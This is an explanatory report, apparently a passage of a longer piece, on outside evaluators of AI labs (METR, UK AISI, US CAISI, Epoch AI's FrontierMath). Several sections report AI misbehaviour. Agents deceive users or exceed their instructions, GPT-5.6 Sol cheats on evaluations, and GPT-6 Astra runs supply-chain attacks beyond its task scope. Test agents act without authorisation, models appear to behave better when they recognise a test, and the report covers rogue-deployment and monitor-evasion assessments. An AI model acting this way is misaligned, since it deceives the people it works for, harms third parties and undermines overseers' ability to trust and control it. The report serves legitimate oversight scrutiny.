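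The non-public information improved METR's judgement of the risk, but the more a conclusion depended on that information, the more power OpenAI had to stop METR from publishing it.

Early access also came too late for the risks METR cared about most. METR pointed out that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model, since OpenAI's own staff could use the model before release and a thief could steal it. METR partly addressed this by also judging whether slightly stronger models would be dangerous. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected six months ahead and concluded that OpenAI's models would probably not be dangerous by April 2026 if progress continued at its recent pace. It could not rule out a sudden jump, which an outsider is badly placed to foresee.

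### From testing models to reviewing arguments

In January 2025, METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argues against relying on tests before release. One alternative is for a lab to write down why it believes its models are safe and let an outsider examine the argument and the evidence. METR was among the reviewers of OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss, and the review led OpenAI to change its procedure. METR then took on a broader review for Anthropic.

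In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also asked key employees questions, including whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

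METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be reasoning towards bad ends without showing it in its written reasoning, in which case Anthropic's tests would not have made it obvious. METR also compared the full report with the public version and found the redactions small and justified. The public cannot judge passages it cannot read, so this review gave it information that model testing could not.

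METR's review led to changes that outsiders can check. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published one lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had resolved many of the original issues by revising its report, and more than these totals suggest, because some of the issues in the final list were new. METR had also asked Anthropic to summarise what it was withholding about the differences between its models, so the public version mentions that METR saw an estimate of the increase in computing behind Opus 4 and gives some details of how Opus 4.1 differed.

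METR was more critical in its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. The model may have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, so its confidence came partly from the release whose safety was in question. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and the version of the report that METR first reviewed was dated 11 February.

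Anthropic revised this report too and sent METR a new version on 3 March. METR published a separate review of each version and recommended the first review to readers, because it covered the report as METR first received it. Publishing a review of the original version is good practice, because if a lab corrects its mistakes before publication, there is otherwise no public record of what an outsider found.

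METR published its sharpest review in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it automated all of it.

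METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of its own tests and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic again prepared changes to the public version, and METR covered these changes in an updated review.

In these three cases, the only recorded changes were to documents. Anthropic had released the models before METR finished its reviews, so the reviews could not have delayed them. A more accurate risk report is still useful, especially if the lab uses the same methods for its next model, but improving a report is not the same as influencing what the lab builds or sells. METR's criticism in the May review did not end its work with Anthropic, and it reviewed two sections of the company's next risk report that autumn.

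### The Frontier Risk Report

Later in May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used AI agents (models that carry out tasks independently) in their own work. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

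The assessment had three parts. METR first examined what agents could do, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It then examined whether agents would try to cause harm, drawing on published incidents, incidents the companies reported privately, and cheating in its own tests. Finally, it studied whether the companies would catch agents that tried. For this part, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitoring systems.

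According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived users or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the work or appear to finish it. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

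METR considered this its most rigorous assessment so far, and said it could state a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects. The assessment concerned what companies did with unreleased models, so no outsider could have made it from released ones. The companies kept some control, however. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could then approve the non-public evidence for use.

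In its progress report, METR named no change that any of the four companies had made in response. The project did affect later tests, because OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the same questionnaire when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol a month later. METR also carried out a second assessment between August and October 2026. A lab that has answered detailed questions about its internal use of AI will find it harder to explain why it can't answer them again, though the 2026 arrangements don't require it to do so.

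### Why METR refuses payment

OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, and METR declines. Barnes (elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum) explained that METR's role includes judging the labs' own arguments about safety, and that it puts independence and trustworthiness first. Declining payment makes hiring harder. METR needs staff who can follow arguments that depend on the details of how labs train their models, and it has to use donations to compete with the labs' salaries for them.

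METR does accept large amounts of free model use. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, for each attempt at a task. At that limit, one attempt at each of its 170 tasks would use more than 5 billion tokens. Donors could pay for some of this when a model is on sale, but an unreleased model has no list price. METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering outside any particular evaluation, which is harder to justify as a necessity. A lab could withdraw free access at any time, and Barnes listed it among the conflicting incentives from which METR is "definitely not immune".

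METR has become stricter about donations. When Barnes wrote her post, METR was open to gifts from lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Governments are a smaller source of money. AISI is among METR's supporters, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance.

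METR refuses money from the labs but has still raised large sums elsewhere. Its first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In late 2025 it sought around $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in the following year (METR, 2025). In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, more than four times its share of the 2024 grant.

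### How much of its standing comes from its ties

METR is best known for measuring models' time horizons, which requires no special relationship with a lab. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5's was about two and a quarter hours. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. Anyone with enough money and time can measure a released model this way, and METR has measured models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement.

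METR's *Why donate?* claims that its research is now central to forecasts of when AI will transform society. METR has an incentive to say this on a fundraising page, but others do use its figures. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for instance, starts its forecast from what fast progress would have looked like on METR's scale. METR's other widely reported result, equally independent of the labs, came from a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Most of the major press coverage that METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists from summer 2025 was about this trial.

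METR had tested GPT-4 and won the Audacious grant before it published any time horizons, so its early reputation must have come from something else, probably including those first pilots. After that, it is hard to separate how much of its reputation came from its public research and how much from its access. A lab that wants the public to believe its safety claims gains more from an evaluator that journalists and forecasters already trust, so the public research probably helped METR get access. That access then let METR make claims about risk that the public figures could not support. If METR had lost all its ties in the summer of 2025, it would still have had its best-known work, but not the checklist answers, the reviews or the Frontier Risk Report.

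By mid-2026, METR was having trouble measuring time horizons reliably. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the general trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

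METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of the model misbehaving, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. But if a later model appeared better behaved, it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that this would be "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because the evaluator would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

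## Government safety institutes and the organisations around them

The British and US governments have so far mostly asked labs for deep access, though they might seem better placed to demand it than a non-profit such as METR. Neither government's institute can block a release or force a lab to hand over a model. The organisations around the institutes hope that a tie to the government will bring them money, influence or access to the labs.

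### The British promises of 2023

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let a new government task force test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he told a technology conference that the labs had promised "early or priority access" for research and safety, though his officials were still trying to work out what that meant.

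The officials began by asking the labs for their models' weights. The labs refused because giving the weights to one government would invite requests from others, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. The officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and admitted in private that it had been a mistake. TIME reports that they came to think it far more important to keep the labs friendly than to press them and risk losing access altogether.

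The government ran its tests on the labs' own computers, so the labs could watch. Some researchers worried that a company might use what it saw to make a model hide unsafe behaviour from the tests. The government and the labs agreed that the labs would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, testers ask about a harmless one that requires the same skills.

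In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, given at Bletchley Park that November, Sunak (2023) announced "a landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. The government also made the task force permanent as the AI Safety Institute, with Google DeepMind among its first partners, according to the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the abbreviation AISI covers both names.

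### A slow start in 2024

Six months after the summit, most of the labs had not kept their commitment. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of technology, listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had made the commitment. It cited recent press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested to their latest models. AI Lab Watch, the blog that had noticed METR's lack of access, found one recent case of a lab sharing a model with an evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had apparently given AISI two Gemini models with their safety training in place, and without permission to fine-tune them.

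AISI gave a more positive account in May 2024, saying it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". Both accounts could be true, since AISI needed only one lab's cooperation to run that test. TIME later identified Gemini Ultra as a model that AISI had tested before launch, and reported that the test found no significant new risks.

It is harder to say whether the other labs broke a promise, because a company could claim to give "early or priority access" without sharing every model before release. Sunak's summit speech was clearer about timing, but he did not say which models the agreement covered, how long the tests would last or how much access the labs would give. AI Lab Watch also found the commitments unclear.

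The Ada Lovelace Institute's main objection to voluntary testing was that, even if everyone acts in good faith, the company chooses which version of a model the government sees, and small changes after the test can undo the model's safety features. The institute wanted a law that would let AISI see training data and block unsafe releases. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by January 2025 it had put none before Parliament.

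AISI's access to models improved without a law. Anthropic said that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 (TechRepublic, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). By November, AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models that were not yet public.

### Why the labs cooperated

British officials thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the UK institute was "world leading", according to Hersey (2024) in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Anthropic was more specific in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which credits governments with deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). Labs can hire good hackers, but people with current secret intelligence are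 harder to recruit. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* also identifies national security information as what the institutes have and the labs lack. Since AISI's testers keep classified material out of the models, this knowledge presumably helps them choose what to test and recognise a dangerous answer.

The labs also get free security work. AISI says it works with developers to inform governments and to help the companies secure their systems. In 2026 its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The team had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested. It passes what it finds to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

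Another attraction is AISI's staff, some of whom have worked at frontier labs and know what to ask the labs for and whom to ask. Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair and former chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of AISI's research directors came from Google DeepMind. Many employees turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies for salaries of up to £145,000, though senior leaders can earn more.

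Their background also raises doubts about independence. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his shares after joining AISI, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of the $900 billion valuation that The Star said it might soon reach. The sale removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but any friendships with people at the company would remain.

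The labs may also cooperate because it makes a law look less urgent. TechRepublic notes that the leading companies had argued for voluntary oversight instead of strict legal requirements. The British government has reason to accommodate the labs because it wants AI companies to invest in the country. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," said Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who thought this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. It is unclear from the labs' public praise for the institute how much each motive matters.

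### What AISI sees and what it publishes

AISI's access has grown since the first chat-interface tests and now allows work that a customer could not do. Labs give it models with some safeguards switched off. In November 2025 it published tests of how Anthropic's models behaved, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026 it was also attacking the monitoring systems that labs use to watch their own AI agents.

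It is less clear how much AISI learns about how labs build their models. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. AISI's own description, as of November, is that it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Access may have improved in between, or the phrase may refer to much less than training data and methods. TIME reported in early 2025 that AISI lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access to examine a model's weights. Irving said AISI would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them.

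AISI publishes a good deal, including testing software that anyone can use, but it withholds many results. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, its own review of 2024, says that results often contain sensitive material and that a test is never a government certificate of safety. TIME found that AISI also often doesn't disclose whether a company acted on its findings, for reasons of security and intellectual property. A government would have security reasons for secrecy in any case, but the intellectual property belongs to the companies, so the secrecy partly protects them.

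### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

AISI's standing was highest in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. Six days after the announcement, it published its results and described the model as "a step up over previous frontier models" in cybersecurity. Because Mythos was not public, few others could check Anthropic's claims about it, and security experts widely cited AISI's findings.

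The tests of GPT-6 Astra show that AISI can publish results that embarrass a lab. OpenAI gave AISI the model before release, and in September AISI reported that, in a simulation, the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. It did this in 29.2% of runs, although the targets were outside the scope of its task, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

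GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, the model attacked only occasionally. OpenAI's filters against this kind of activity were off during the tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI thought the model might also attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

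OpenAI had already released the model when AISI published these findings. There is no public evidence that the test delayed or changed the release, though AISI may have secured changes privately.

A later test had a more visible effect. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI disclosed a set-up mistake, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models also lacked the safeguards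 of the public versions.

AISI gave the results to the prime minister before he declared that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The results may not have prompted his statement. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations resist hackers, had advised AISI on its harder tests. The NCSC used these results to urge companies to strengthen their networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale two weeks before AISI published, so again the test informed the government's response but did not delay the product's release.

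Access to dangerous models also exposed AISI to a risk it had not faced when testing models through a chat window. During a routine cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents it was running took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. Repeated accidents of this kind could make labs less willing to trust an institute with unreleased models, although Anthropic and OpenAI had similar accidents that year.

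### The US institute and its change of purpose

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute at the same time as Britain, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. In August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to new models before and after release.

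The US and British institutes published their first joint evaluation in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found it better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, could "routinely" defeat its safeguards. A joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The US institute had about a tenth of the British institute's funding, so it clearly benefited from sharing the work. Britain gained a partner whose government has legal authority over most of the leading labs.

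Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 put the US institute's future in doubt, because many Republicans saw it as an obstacle to growth. In June his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. AISI had also dropped "safety" from its name four months earlier, but the American change went further. CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in the government, and its aims now include improving products and learning how American AI compares with foreign competitors.

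The labs kept working with CAISI after its change of name. A month later, in July, OpenAI and CAISI were looking for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to the product and found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, then found that they could by combining them with an attack on the AI model itself. OpenAI says the work led to fixes. This is better evidence of influence than most in this field, because the company itself has described a specific problem it had missed.

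In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new administration's priorities, though NIST did not list the changes.

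Microsoft signed a similar agreement with AISI at the same time. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said testing was essential to building trust in advanced AI and would help the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

CAISI's position remained weak, although it had agreements with many labs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the agency has no permanent legal standing, and reports that one director, Collin Burns, lost the post after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Ties to a lab that the administration distrusted could end an appointment at CAISI, whereas lab experience had helped people get senior jobs at the institute in London.

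In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell what the labs had agreed to or whether they were complying.

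### Members of the US consortium

The Commerce Department launched a consortium around the US institute in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including frontier labs, other companies, universities and non-profits. Members signed research agreements with NIST and joined working groups on subjects such as testing methods. Membership gave small organisations a chance to shape federal guidance and to sit in the same groups as OpenAI and Google. With so many members, the consortium can't have given any of them much exclusive information.

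Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the members a revised agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from them, and it asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". It had also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. One working group was to develop tests that would strengthen America's position in AI.

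Members who had joined to study discrimination by AI systems or develop ways to mark synthetic images lost the government's support for that work within weeks of the new administration taking office. NIST had not expelled them, and they could continue the work elsewhere. But they had joined to influence federal guidance, and the government had dropped their subjects from its agenda. The change favoured members interested in security or competitiveness.

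### Scale AI, the first outside evaluator

In February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, the US institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to evaluate models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale's research laboratory would together design tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models, and could choose whether to share the results with the government.

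Scale AI argued that the arrangement would save governments from building their own testing facilities, which it called "a costly and time-consuming project". It also hoped to set up similar programmes with other countries' institutes. Scale stood to gain because it would help write the tests and then run them for developers, with the government's name attached. It already had federal business, including a one-year Defense Department contract in 2024 to devise tests for language models, so the institute's choice of Scale may have reflected the company's government ties as much as it added to them.

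The arrangement had a weakness from the start, because Scale's main business was selling training data to AI developers, so the companies it would test were its actual or potential customers. The announcement listed no developers that had signed up. In June 2025 Meta, a developer of frontier models, paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. After that, a rival lab would have had good reason to hesitate before sending Scale an unreleased model.

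NIST then moved towards doing more testing itself. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. NIST was building the kind of facility that Scale had said governments could do without, though this doesn't prove that the arrangement with Scale had ended.

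CAISI still works with outside organisations, but on narrower problems. In March 2026 it began two projects, one with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems without revealing confidential data, and one with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government (Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

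### British grants and partners

AISI has more money to give away. In October 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for research on keeping society safe as the use of AI spreads, and in April 2025 it announced 20 awards, worth at most £4 million in total. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, chose its first 60 research projects in February 2026. By then AISI and its partners had put together £27 million for it, or £450,000 per project if divided equally. AISI has also paid Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work.

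Government money is valuable to recipients partly because an organisation that wants to judge the labs, as METR does, can accept it without depending on the companies it studies. But recipients then depend on a government, and the US consortium's experience shows how quickly a government can change its funding priorities.

There is little evidence that a grant from AISI has helped an organisation gain access to a lab. Some partners have worked with AISI and a lab on the same project. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, joined AISI and Anthropic in a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by planting material in its training data. But an organisation good enough to work with AISI is likely to attract labs as well, and vice versa. The security firm Irregular worked with AISI to show that evaluators need large computing budgets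 to find out what a model can do. It had already tested OpenAI's models by then, so its tie to AISI cannot explain that access.

Other public bodies benefit most clearly from AISI's ties. The NCSC gets early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. Australia has also learned from Britain's example. Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, Australia opened its own institute the next year, and the two institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings. The Star reported that month that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach, though the voluntary framework it finalised in August is too secret to compare with Britain's.

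Policy influence has mostly come through individuals. Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser while also serving as AISI's chief technology officer. Henry de Zoete had advised a prime minister on AI before becoming AISI's director in 2026. An institute employee may end up advising the head of government, but grant recipients cannot count on that opportunity.

### Britain and the United States compared

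| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | About $10 million in 2026 |
| Labs that have agreed to pre-release testing | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | The same four and xAI |
| Classified work | Testers keep secrets out of the models, as TIME described in 2025 | Agreements allow testing in classified settings |
| Public record | Named reports on models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased |
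| Power to block a release | None | None |

AISI's budget is almost nine times CAISI's at the exchange rate The Star used. The money pays for more staff and harder tests, and probably explains much of AISI's reputation. CAISI's advantage is that most frontier labs are based in the US, so neglecting it may offend the government that regulates them and buys their products, whereas labs that neglect AISI lose some useful help.

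Both institutes get unreleased models, often with safeguards removed, and the labs respond to their findings. AISI had access to Mythos that no other foreign government had. The organisations around the institutes got much less. They received grants, a place in a working group or an official title, while any access to frontier models mostly stayed with the institutes.

AISI's ties to the labs survived the defeat of the prime minister who had negotiated them, and most of its best-known tests came afterwards. It helped that Labour also wanted an institute and that the labs had come to value its work. CAISI's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic survived a much sharper political change, but with new terms and a new purpose. Members of the consortium lacked the labs' bargaining power, because the government still needed the labs' models but could do without research on fairness.

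AISI has published damaging findings about a model whose developer it relies on for access, which is a good sign of independence, but it decides case by case what to make public. CAISI's record is harder to judge because much of its work concerns unreleased or classified matters. Both institutes can warn a government privately, which METR's contracts may have prevented it from doing. Ministers then decide whether to act, but no law lets them stop a release on the basis of a test result.

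## A benchmark paid for by a lab: Epoch AI and FrontierMath

AISI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to interview AI researchers. Epoch also takes money from the labs whose progress it tracks, which METR refuses to do. OpenAI paid for Epoch's best-known project, a mathematics test called FrontierMath. For six weeks after the launch, Epoch did not publicly disclose the funding, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it.

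### Why Epoch wanted a sponsor

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. It has several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer, which the model submits as a short computer program, so a computer can mark it. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training. According to Epoch, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems when the benchmark launched in November 2024.

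Problems of this kind are expensive. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader estimated the total cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. The reader based this on Epoch's job advertisements, in which Epoch offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, plus pay for a project leader and some regular contributors. Epoch publishes the size of its larger grants but not of its contracts with labs, so this outsider's guess is the best figure available.

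Epoch had other funding. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $4.1 million in general support in April 2024 from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. The highest cost estimate is about half of that grant, which also had to pay for the rest of Epoch's research. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch approached several possible funders before choosing OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot.

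### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. The agreement let it see all the questions and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own models as often as it liked, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch to run it.

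Epoch meant the 50 withheld solutions as a check. If a model did much better on problems whose answers OpenAI had than on the others, that would suggest it had learned the answers. But Epoch was still finalising this set in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced a score. The check was also incomplete, since OpenAI would have the questions and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

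OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder problems, known as Tier 4 (the original 300 are Tiers 1–3), and Epoch withheld more of these. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, excluding the few problems Epoch has made public, OpenAI has all 290 questions in Tiers 1–3 and 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions for the other 20.

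Epoch had only what its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, called a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Readers on LessWrong urged him to get it in writing, and one offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. One of the mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Epoch did not mention training in its fuller statement on the agreement.

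### The order of disclosure

Epoch's paper on FrontierMath, published on 7 November 2024, did not mention OpenAI. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company and had asked for it before the launch. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. Many people reasonably concluded that only Epoch would have the answers. At least one news outlet reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

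On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a new reasoning model, and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best was 2%. About seven hours before the announcement, Epoch had added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays the claim that the more than 60 mathematicians involved still did not know about OpenAI's involvement after the announcement.

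A contractor on the project made that claim in the January 2025 LessWrong post. It was probably too broad, since Epoch said it had told some mathematicians that a lab was paying, though not which one. But the complaint was widely shared. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics, reported that six significant contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known, according to the TechCrunch article *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

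Besiroglu replied under the post, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying or what data OpenAI had. He thought Epoch should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians.

The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence. Epoch acknowledged soon afterwards that it had always been free to tell contributors that *an* AI company was the sponsor. One commenter suspected that Epoch kept quiet because some mathematicians would have refused to take part. Another thought the staff who recruited them might not have known the terms. The public record doesn't show which is right. Either way, people decided whether to take part, and for how much pay, without knowing a fact that mattered to some of them.

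### Whether the tie distorted the scores

Fortune (2025) reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Others suspected that OpenAI had trained on the answers, but there is no public evidence that it did. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The timing partly supports his claim, because the mathematicians seem to have started writing the problems only a few months before the o3 announcement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

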